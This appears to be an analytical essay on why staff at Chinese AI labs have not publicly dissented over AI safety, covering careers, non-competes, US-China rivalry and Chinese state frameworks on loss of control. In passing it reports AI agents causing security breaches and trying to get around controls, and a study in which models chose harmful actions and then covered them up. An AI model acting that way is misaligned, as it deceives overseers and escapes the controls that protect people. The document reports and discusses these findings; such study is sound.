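*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers job adverts from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. On average, these companies asked for 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 years at the American labs in the comparison. Part of the gap comes from counting adverts with no stated requirement as zero. Among adverts that give a figure, the Chinese average is 3.4 years. Nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering jobs were for campus recruits.

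A student who publicly accused a lab of recklessness could lose the placement, the computing power needed for a thesis and the goodwill of a professor who wants to send more students there. But an intern probably has few shares to lose and will soon leave anyway.

Being junior may have more effect on what people find out. Coxon quit because of a conversation with Anthropic's research leadership. A 24-year-old on a placement is less likely to have such a conversation, though it's easier in a company of 200 people than in one of several thousand.

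Chinese researchers also gain less from becoming public figures. Lambert thinks American scientists do better when they speak up for their own work, and some become famous by appearing on long podcasts. He found no similar route to fame in China. He had also heard that American labs sometimes have to pay top researchers to stop complaining that their ideas were left out of the final model, though he wasn't sure this was true.

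Chinese researchers can still find an audience if they want one. Liu Shengyu's essay had a huge readership, and a reader of Interconnects recommended the Chinese interviewer Zhang Xiaojun as "a more intelligent Lex", meaning the American podcaster Lex Fridman.

Researchers told Lambert that moving between labs is normal, and that people often choose the one with the best current "vibes". The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people complain less when they can easily leave. An engineer who dislikes how one Beijing lab handles safety can take a job at another nearby without telling anyone why. But researchers in San Francisco can do the same, so the ease of changing jobs can't explain why only the American labs have had a public safety dissenter like Coxon.

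### Non-competes and shares

A non-compete agreement bars a departing employee from joining a competitor or starting one for a set period. California refuses to enforce almost all of them. *Legally Supported Bullying?* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a growing number of scandals in China about companies abusing these agreements.

Chinese law allows non-competes only for senior staff, technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, but many employers impose them more widely, according to Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026*. Companies including Tencent and ByteDance have used them to stop even junior workers from moving to rivals, according to KrASIA's *China's tech workers trapped in jobs by noncompete contracts*. The Financial Times reported that the e-commerce company Pinduoduo put a former employee under surveillance, and that he lost the arbitration case that followed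 and owed the company about twice what he had earned in his year there.

There is no good public evidence of how DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or Alibaba's Qwen team use these agreements. If they have them, the agreements don't seem to stop prominent researchers from leaving. ByteDance reportedly hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek in 2026. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) describes two more departures. Luo Fuli, a key contributor to DeepSeek's V3 model, now leads Xiaomi's AI work, and Lin Junyang, who led Qwen, left Alibaba and founded a lab in which Tencent has reportedly invested. The article also repeats an unverified report that DeepSeek made its investors promise not to recruit its staff. DeepSeek would have less need of such a promise if its employment contracts reliably stopped staff from leaving for rivals.

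A non-compete doesn't stop anyone from criticising a former employer, and it shouldn't stop them from joining a university, which doesn't compete with DeepSeek. But a company could punish a critic by enforcing an agreement it would otherwise have ignored. According to Freshfields' *Navigating China's evolving non-compete landscape*, new Chinese guidance makes this a little easier by letting employers require former staff to report where they work, but it also limits damages to five times what the company paid the employee not to compete.

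Money is a simpler reason to keep quiet. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Bingyan Wang, 2026) reports that Guo's pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. ByteDance also gives its AI staff special stock options to retain them, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*. DeepSeek's first outside investors valued it at more than $50 billion in June 2026, and shares in Zhipu and MiniMax already trade in Hong Kong.

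But staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also own very valuable shares, and some of them spoke out. No Chinese lab is known to have used a non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's old one, although OpenAI's went unreported for years.

### How many people work on safety?

Of the seven Western insiders who spoke out after the July petition, all but Coxon worked on AI safety or on managing dangerous capabilities. Benton had led an Anthropic team that studied how to supervise AI systems smarter than people. Robinson had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve OpenAI model releases.

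If Chinese labs have far fewer such people, we should expect far fewer dissenters. In the earlier invented workforce of 3,000, with 20% of staff worried, we would expect 4.2 dissenters at the Western rate. If the rate were one-seventh as high because the labs employ nobody like Benton or Robinson, the expected number would fall to 0.6, and the chance of having no dissenters would rise from 1.5% to 55%.

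This exaggerates the effect because Chinese labs do employ safety researchers, as White found. One person is also a poor basis for estimating how often everyone else speaks out. Still, it shows that the size of safety teams could matter as much as fear does.

No reliable public figures exist for the size of the safety teams at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot. According to Zhitong Finance's *IPO News* (2025), Zhipu's prospectus put research and development staff at 74% of the company, which would be around 650 people, but this category covers everyone from chip specialists to safety testers. The first environmental, social and governance report from Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026), Zhipu's formal name, is a better place to look for a breakdown because it has a section on the ethics of science and technology.

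Published safety evaluations give a rough idea of which companies do safety work. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, reviewed ten major Chinese companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not necessarily for every release. Labenz, who cited the review on The Cognitive Revolution, had the impression that established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent did more safety work than the start-ups, which were mostly racing to catch up. But a handful of people can run an evaluation, so a published one is weak evidence of how many people work on safety full time.

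Labs may have small safety teams because their managers worry less about catastrophic risk. If so, the career explanation partly depends on the first of the five explanations, and headcounts alone can't separate the two.

### Where the Western leavers went

Benton and Engels both left for METR, founded by former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that METR can test the strongest internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A researcher who moves there can therefore criticise the labs and still see what they are building.

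Chughtai joined BlueDot Impact. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote independent audits of AI companies. Huxiu wrote that he didn't want the companies to mark their own homework.

Labenz thinks almost the entire Western AI safety field grew out of nonprofits like these. For years most people considered their ideas very strange, but the founders needed only one wealthy donor to take them seriously and didn't need the government's permission.

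Labenz found nothing similar in China. Chinese nonprofits face a restrictive approval process, and most work on obvious social problems. Political activism is out of the question, and donors prefer causes that everyone can agree on. So most Chinese safety research happens in universities, where people advance step by step and try not to seem too weird. Labenz had spent only two weeks in the country and qualified his account with "as far as I can tell."

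Concordia and Tsinghua University's AI safety hub are partial exceptions. Concordia does much of the work that a Western safety nonprofit would do. The Tsinghua hub launched in July 2026, and speakers at the launch named Constellation, in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models to follow. The hub might eventually give worried lab staff somewhere to go, although Tsinghua also supplies the labs with interns.

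Foreign nonprofits can't easily fill the gap, because since 2017 Chinese law has required them to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor before opening an office. Moving to a nonprofit abroad is also difficult, because top AI staff need official approval to travel. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told Grace Shao that visa problems make it very hard for Chinese researchers to enter the United States.

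### How this could lead to fewer dissenters

The lack of nonprofits probably starts to matter before anyone joins a lab. Some of the Western researchers who later quit had joined their labs because they worried about the dangers of AI. Some people who take courses at organisations like BlueDot also go on to work at labs. A PhD student in Beijing who joins Moonshot because his university has no chips may never have met anyone who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously.

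How Chinese AI companies started may also matter. A guest on the Cognitive Revolution episode *Inside China's AI Ecosystem* saw less alignment research in China and suggested that this might be because the country has a shorter history of labs explicitly trying to build AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic both presented safety as part of their reason for existing, which gave people worried about AI a reason to apply and later a promise to hold the company to.

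A new recruit who starts to worry needs somebody to talk to. Coxon said Anthropic employees wrote essays arguing with one another about the company's direction. He said you could politely tell a colleague that he was about to lead the world to destruction, then end the Zoom call on good terms. These exchanges apparently changed very little at the company, but a frightened researcher would have quickly learned that others felt the same way.

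At a lab where nobody raises the subject, the same researcher might decide he had misunderstood something. He couldn't count on academics to correct him, since even Labenz's safety professor didn't talk about doom with colleagues. Kuran's problem of hidden opinions can arise even when nobody is afraid, because people who are busy and never discuss the subject can fail to discover that they agree.

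Finally, someone who speaks out still needs to earn a living. American nonprofits may see a public break with a lab as a sign of seriousness, but a Chinese university department that depends on companies for computing power has good reason to see it as a liability.

### Coxon didn't need a safety job

Coxon is a counterexample to that last step. He worked on making models more capable, and he had no nonprofit job waiting when he quit Anthropic, four months after joining in May. He said he planned not to take part, to resign and probably to tell everyone, and that he had no idea what he would do after that.

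Like him, Hubinger and Marks spoke out without moving to a nonprofit, criticising the industry while keeping their jobs at Anthropic. Of the seven critics, only Benton, Engels and Chughtai are known to have gone to safety nonprofits. Even if all three would have stayed silent without those jobs, there would still have been four dissenters.

METR mattered to Engels because it let him do the work he thought was most important. He didn't need it for the salary, since he had offers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

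Having no job to go to afterwards is probably the least important part of the career explanation. The lack of worried recruits and colleagues could matter more, because it would also affect people who never plan to leave. Even Coxon had those colleagues, and after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic he could presumably afford some time without a salary, which a PhD student on a placement probably couldn't.

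A talented Chinese engineer who spoke out might not stay unemployed for long. Companies that pay millions of dollars for a researcher might hire someone who had publicly criticized a competitor's safety record, but they would be less willing to hire someone who had said the whole industry should slow down.

### The protest over working hours

Many Chinese tech workers have complained publicly about their employers. In March 2019 anonymous developers created a GitHub page called 996.ICU, meaning that people who work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, will end up in intensive care. More than 200,000 users starred (bookmarked) the page, and contributors listed companies with such hours, including Alibaba. Several Chinese web browsers blocked the page, but it stayed on GitHub. In 2021 China's Supreme People's Court declared 996 schedules illegal.

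So Chinese engineers do protest, but working hours are much easier to protest about than extinction. Everyone who works a 72-hour week knows it and can confirm it without revealing a secret. The law already supported the workers' position, and they wanted something specific that would improve their own lives.

Someone who warns about a catastrophe takes a personal risk to benefit billions of strangers, most of whom will never know. They may also be wrong. An anonymous warning is safer to give but much less convincing. Thousands of anonymous complaints about overtime are good evidence of overtime, but anyone could write an anonymous post about a dangerous model, as the unverified comment on Interconnects shows.

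The working-hours protest makes the silence about safety more surprising in one respect, because a collective labour protest is politically riskier than a lone engineer's remarks about AI. But it took place in 2019, and starring a page under a pseudonym is a very small act. The protest also didn't end overwork in the industry. When Kevin Xu visited the labs in 2026, some researchers were working through a national holiday, and he thought they were probably sleeping on cots in the hallway.

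### Is it just Chinese culture?

Some visitors leaned toward cultural explanations. Kevin Xu called the researchers' habit of leaving society's problems to the government "quintessentially Confucian in some ways". But when Labenz asked whether anyone in China was trying to build AI on Confucian values, a professor replied that his own generation were all engineers and probably knew less about traditional philosophy than any other in Chinese history.

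Xu's own explanation, that ordinary researchers have few ways to influence policy, was mainly about institutions. Institutional conditions also explain much of what looked like modesty or lack of curiosity. Lambert told Shao that the students who help build language models at his own American institute also see their job as making the model better. He added that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on his meetings in China, and that some researchers' managers were there too. Most junior employees anywhere would stick to technical subjects under those conditions.

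Shao also doubted that the young were as conformist as Lambert's account implied. She found many of China's younger entrepreneurs confident and individualistic.

The best evidence against a purely cultural explanation comes from people who have changed institutions. Shengjia Zhao of Meta and the other signatories of the July petition who grew up in China went to the same kinds of schools as their counterparts at DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that upbringing didn't stop them from signing. However, people who emigrate may have been more outspoken to begin with, and years in California could have changed their minds about the risk.

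## National development and rivalry with the United States

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that leading AI labs must slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Many people in China concluded that the Americans wanted to hold China back.

If staff at Chinese labs think so too, a worried engineer has two more reasons to keep quiet. A public warning would seem to help a rival that restricts chip exports to China. And an engineer who thinks the main danger is a few American companies controlling the best AI may feel that they are already acting responsibly by building cheap, open models.

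### How China answered the calls to slow down

Amodei's proposals gave Chinese readers many reasons to object. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the US government to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China and to act against smugglers. He also wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wondered what that cooperation would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

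The Foreign Ministry replied on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Without claiming that AI was safe, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development.

The state-run newspaper Global Times was much harsher. The day before, it had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On 18 September it published an investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which concluded that the real motive for the calls was market dominance. Its reporters pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news broke of Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Anthropic had also signed very large contracts for computing power, and OpenAI had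 just released GPT-6 Astra. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, said that safety tests and audits would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who can afford them.

This is decent evidence that the companies would profit from the rules they wanted. It doesn't show that they were lying about the danger, because people can have selfish reasons for saying something true. Coxon and Benton, who had left Anthropic, described the danger in much the same way.

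On 30 November, Amodei and Altman published new essays saying that their companies had slowed down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Two days after the essays appeared, senior Chinese experts discussed the slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He opposed holding AI back "simply because of one concern or another" (quoted in Faisal). But he would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on a South China Morning Post report. Coxon's fears are largely about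 such systems.

The other speakers differed from Gao. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. Like Benton, he also wanted companies to be required to report incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it, a concern that applies to DeepSeek as much as to OpenAI.

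So a Chinese engineer could call for compulsory incident reports and agree with Gong, but calling for a slowdown would be much harder. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears* (2026).

The government had also taken its position before the September dispute. In July, Xi Jinping objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Two weeks later, just after the employees' petition, Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

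### Why a warning could look like helping the other side

Moonshot is the clearest example. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American officials accused it of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. They threatened an investigation and sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

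If a Moonshot engineer had then written that K3 was dangerous and that the company had rushed it, American officials could have quoted the post to justify sanctions, which would have hurt the engineer's colleagues. Coxon had no similar worry, because nothing he wrote about Anthropic was likely to help China cut off the company's supply of chips.

Chinese labs are also behind American ones, so a slowdown would affect them differently. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026, senior people at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed American chip controls. One analyst suspected them of lobbying their own government to let them buy better Nvidia chips.

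They might dislike a slowdown because it would preserve the American lead if both countries took part. By a rough estimate, American labs are seven months ahead. If labs in both countries worked at half speed for 14 months, each side would make the progress that takes seven months at the current pace, and the gap would stay the same. If only the American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would make a full 14 months of progress in that time and catch up.

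This is too generous to Chinese labs, which learn a lot from American models and might slow down as they got closer. Still, an engineer who badly wants China to catch up should oppose a shared slowdown and welcome a purely American one. Tighter chip controls would make a shared slowdown even worse from that engineer's point of view. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told the journalist Liza Lin that Amodei's proposal looks hypocritical from China, where people already feel slowed down by the export controls he supports. Lin interviewed Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists for *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (roughly "China has no time for AI panic"; Lin, 2026).

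### Open models as an ethical position

Western researchers who worry about AI often have to ask whether they should be building it at all. Liu Shengyu asked himself something similar, and part of his answer was that DeepSeek gives powerful AI away. If the danger is that Anthropic or OpenAI will control everything, working hard at DeepSeek is a way to fight it, and quitting in protest would only help the American companies.

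The Chinese government and state media also like open models. In its investigation, the Global Times said that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, and it presented them as a challenge to the power of a few American companies.

The Hugging Face break-in seemed to support the idea that openness makes people safer. When the company's staff uploaded details of the attack to commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the request, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu that they could run on their own computers. The Chinese news agency Xinhua wrote that the model had saved the day. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, however, the staff mostly used it afterwards to work out what had happened, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found no evidence that open models did much to stop the attack in real time.

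Kevin Xu wrote on Interconnected that openness was a "quasi-religion" at some of the labs he visited. One lab leader told him that releasing a model keeps researchers honest, because outsiders can check whether it's as good as they say. But the labs most committed to releasing their largest models belonged to big companies that could afford it. Other labs saw little point in giving away models with more than a trillion parameters, which hardly anyone can run at home, and preferred to charge for access. Lambert also thought the labs were being practical, since they get useful feedback from outside developers, and wrote on Interconnects that they are "not necessarily absolutists".

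The ethical argument for open models is strongest at DeepSeek and much weaker at ByteDance, which keeps most of its best models closed. ByteDance engineers can't say that their work keeps AI out of the hands of a few big companies, because ByteDance is one of those companies. Nobody at ByteDance is known to have dissented either, so belief in open models can't be the whole explanation.

Free models also address only one of the two fears, because they make it harder for one company to control AI but do nothing to stop AI from escaping human control.

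### How Chinese technologists came to distrust Anthropic

Chinese experts have sometimes accepted American warnings about AI as sincere. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 in an open letter. Several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the letter and warned that progress was "too fast", according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China the previous autumn, but the institute didn't ask for more restrictions in the letter.

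Western warnings about AI were still getting a fair hearing in China in the spring of 2026. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays on advanced AI, including Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January. Of these sources, 85% summarised the essays without taking sides. An influential WeChat account even called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

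But the Chinese versions often left out the parts about China. US-China rivalry was a major theme of all four essays, yet only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% did for Amodei's essay. A financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves, partly to avoid trouble and partly because their readers cared more about technology.

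Many Chinese readers had therefore read that Amodei feared AI, but not that he feared their government. This may explain a reaction that Zhang, who translated Liu's essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, got at a conference in Seoul that summer. When she told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls because he thinks democracies must dominate AI, the man was baffled and could hardly believe that Amodei had no other reason.

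At the end of August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel run by the state broadcaster, accused Anthropic of suffering from an "American disease", saying the company was so sure of its own goodness that it wanted to decide humanity's future. The channel's more serious argument was that if an American company gets to define AI safety, that company's competitors will always count as unsafe.

Amodei's September essay then seemed to prove the channel right. According to Zhang, Chinese political analysts had long looked for a coordinated American plot, but technologists grew up thinking that they and their American counterparts shared hopes for technology and an interest in making money. They were furious to discover that some Americans see a new Cold War. Commenters on Liu's essay called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism.

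People who comment on a viral attack on Anthropic probably disliked the company already, and most of them may never have trained a model. Lambert had found a very different mood in May, when most of the AI developers he talked to were obsessed with Claude, although Anthropic doesn't allow its use in China. He wrote that "the cut-throat geopolitical conversation" familiar in America had not reached the researchers at all. They may have been hiding resentment from an American guest, but their enthusiasm for Claude makes a hidden grudge against Anthropic seem unlikely.

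If the anger was new in September, it can't explain why nobody at a Chinese lab spoke out in 2024 or 2025. At most, it makes dissent harder from now on.

### Do lab staff believe it, or just repeat it?

The engineers and safety specialists who talked to Lin said they knew about the existential risks. For now, though, they saw loss of control as a specifically American problem, and they were much more interested in catching up.

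They were at least partly wrong about that. Lin mentions that agents from leading labs in both countries had caused a series of security breaches over the previous two months. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, gives a better version of their view in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). He says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, expecting American labs to solve the hard problems of alignment and security and planning to build on the results. The plan has a flaw, because OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough.

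Distrust of the slowdown is easier to defend. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. Jeff Wu, who used to work at Anthropic, also doubts the company's reasons for racing. A Chinese engineer could reach the same conclusions by reading posts on X.

Liu probably meant what he wrote. He posted his essay hours before the Foreign Ministry replied to Amodei, so he wasn't repeating the ministry. State media had attacked Anthropic two weeks earlier, and he could have been echoing that, but someone reciting a safe official line would be very unlikely to mention Hitler and joke about the censors.

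Other people are more careful. A software entrepreneur asked Lin not to name him because the subject was sensitive. It is hard to judge whether people who express distrust of Anthropic are sincere, because that view is popular, approved by the state and good for business. People who think Amodei is right about the danger have good reason to keep quiet, so we would hear much the same thing whether 95% of lab staff agreed with Liu or only 60% did.

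### American staff are in a race too

American lab employees also work under a government that describes AI as a race with China. The day after Amodei published his essay, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he later called fears of extinction a hoax. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it's all over if America loses AI to China. More than 1,100 people signed the July petition anyway. Rivalry alone can't be enough to keep people quiet, so something else must strengthen its effect in China.

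Americans may not feel the rivalry as personally. Sihao Huang, a researcher who had talked to engineers in both countries, told 80,000 Hours that engineers in Shenzhen were anxious to catch up with the United States, while an engineer at DeepMind was probably more worried about Anthropic and OpenAI than about Alibaba. But Chinese researchers also worry about domestic competitors. When Kevin Xu visited, the competitor they feared most was ByteDance.

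Being behind doesn't seem to be enough either. Meta is well behind Anthropic, but dozens of its employees signed the petition.

Sanctions are a more promising explanation, but Zhipu is a counterexample. The United States put the company on an export blacklist in January 2025. Nine months later its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Like the 2023 letter, the statement didn't ask anyone to keep chips from China. Chinese experts and executives seem able to support Western warnings that don't include demands for export controls. However, a chief executive's freedom to sign such a statement is weak evidence of what his staff may say.

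The remaining difference between the two countries is how much room people have to disagree. An American who thinks Trump is wrong about AI can find members of Congress, newspapers and most of his colleagues who agree. A Chinese engineer who called for a slowdown would be contradicting the government during a dispute with a foreign power, and would have no opposition party to turn to. Rivalry probably matters, but mainly because it increases that political risk.

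Rivalry should encourage one kind of dissent, which is criticism of American labs. A DeepSeek engineer could accuse OpenAI of risking everyone's lives. State-led channels on Weibo promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model" after the Hugging Face break-in, so the accusation would have been popular and quite safe. It would also have met all four conditions for public safety dissent, because it criticises the industry over catastrophic risk.

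No prominent case of this is known. Liu came closest, but he feared what Anthropic would do with AI, not what AI would do by itself. If hundreds of Chinese lab staff were terrified and only patriotism kept them quiet, a few should have taken such an easy opportunity. Perhaps most of them aren't very frightened, or perhaps they know that their own agents also try to get around controls and would rather avoid the comparison.

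## Concern that goes through universities, companies and the state

Many people in China talk openly about losing control of AI, including the president and people who run laboratories or advise ministers. Perhaps worried lab employees don't need to address the public because they can reach such people in private.

Concern raised through universities, companies and the state would explain the engineers' public silence only if the engineers themselves use these channels. An engineer at Zhipu who is frightened by a model might, for example, tell a manager or a regulator instead of writing about it on WeChat. If professors and officials discuss catastrophic risk while the engineers say nothing to anyone, that would show that people in China can discuss the danger, but it wouldn't explain why those closest to it don't.

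### Scientists with access to officials

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists have written joint statements about catastrophic risk since 2023. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

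People close to the government read these statements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an article in which researchers at a national laboratory quoted warnings from a later meeting in Venice. The article appeared in a journal that a state cybersecurity body oversees.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, introduced the "45-degree line" in a 2024 speech. The line runs across a graph with an AI system's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. A developer who stays on the line improves safety as much as capability. The two have no common unit, so the angle can't be measured, but it gives Chinese scientists a polite way to say that safety has fallen behind. Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that China is visibly below the line today, and that people in the field there don't much dispute it.

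Zhou can also turn his concerns into rules. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he chairs a new AI safety working group at TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI.

The best-connected group is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which several Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and concludes that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it didn't appear to test companies' models.

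Concordia AI lists eight founding members of the body that speaks for China on the dangers of advanced AI models: three universities and research institutes, three state-backed laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks. None is a company, so the founders do not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, which employ some of the people who know most about China's best models.

It isn't clear how much these scientists influence policy. Singer and colleagues thought a speech by Xi Jinping might reflect the scientists' thinking, but suspected that the government backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in global discussions. Geopolitechs was more sceptical, observing in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that many academic debates seemed to have little influence on policymaking.

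Still, engineers may find this route easier to use than the membership list suggests. Many of the people building models at Chinese labs are PhD students, and a worried student could talk to a supervisor who knows Yao or Xue. That conversation would leave no public record.

### Research and risk ratings

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half-year. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Its host, Nathan Labenz, estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred.

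Some of these papers are as alarming as those from safety researchers in Berkeley. In one from March 2025, researchers from Tsinghua and an institute that Yao leads tested 12 language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose harmful actions without malicious prompting and then tried to cover them up.

Most of the authors seem to work outside the frontier labs, though. Concordia AI's newsletter for early 2025 picked out seven technical papers. Only one came from the seven companies in this comparison. In it, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy studied whether a debate between two strong models could help a weaker model supervise them. Another had authors at the social media company Xiaohongshu. The rest came mainly from universities and state-backed institutes.

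Seven papers chosen for their interest aren't a representative sample, and a student interning at Moonshot might publish under a university's name. But lab staff did work on how to control systems smarter than people in the Alibaba paper, and they presumably take the problem seriously. Writing about a technique for supervising powerful models is very different from telling Alibaba that it shouldn't build them yet.

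Concordia AI also rates 47 frontier models, plotting their capability against their safety in five areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic do best. Labenz thought that without those two companies, most of the reported safety gap between American and Chinese models would disappear.

He also pointed out that Concordia AI publishes the ratings openly in Chinese and English, without apparent difficulty. Some of the findings are unflattering, as in a May 2026 headline in its *AI Safety in China*, which said that safeguards against misuse were improving "while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". So people in Beijing can publish unwelcome facts about frontier models under their organisation's name. But they don't work at a lab, so Alibaba can't sack them for it, and they have no inside knowledge of an unreleased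 model.

### Warnings from the top

The Chinese government has warned in writing about loss of control over AI since September 2024, when TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework does not rule out that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, traces how this language developed.

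The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence before the grab for resources, and a principle of "preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, the same month as the American resignations.

The framework doesn't bind companies, though the 2025 version might preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents. They told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and listed "operational loss of control" among the risks.

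In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said AI should "always remain under human control" and called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems to ensure that it does. He also said safeguards against loss of control must improve more rapidly as AI advances.

By "loss of control", Xi may have meant more than the Communist Party losing control of society. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz called that narrower reading incomplete rather than wrong, and thought Xi sounded much more worried about AI safety than the American vice-president, J.D. Vance. The framework also refers to AI copying itself and seeking power, which is hard to explain as a worry about dissidents.

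A Chinese engineer who says that AI might escape human control is therefore repeating something the president has said. That makes the topic safer but a public warning less newsworthy. Coxon got so much attention partly because he said what many people thought companies were hiding. To add anything to Xi's speech, an engineer in Hangzhou would have to take the risk of naming a company that was failing to keep its AI under control.

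### What companies tell regulators

Labenz heard that Chinese AI companies are in touch with the government's internet regulator, the CAC, every week and sometimes every day. A public chatbot must normally pass a provincial review and then a national one. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed this filing process, and another 435 applications and functions had gone through a simpler registration, according to Huxiu.

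The process can slow companies down. In 2023 the government kept Chinese rivals to ChatGPT off the market for about six months while it wrote standards. Officials who can delay Alibaba's product could presumably also act on a warning from one of its engineers.

But most of this contact is about what chatbots say. Under rules from 2023, a company that finds illegal content must remove it, adjust the model and report the matter to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these duties have no direct connection to catastrophic risk. TC260 has published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they don't explicitly address frontier risks.

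Zhipu is better prepared than the rules require. It told the institute that it has a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, a named incident commander, and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular dangers. It also said it had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year.

If an unreleased GLM model tried to escape, Zhipu could tell officials quickly, but the company would decide whether to do so. An engineer who thinks his managers are the problem can't use a protocol they run. The staff who talk to the CAC every week are probably compliance officers, not the people training the models.

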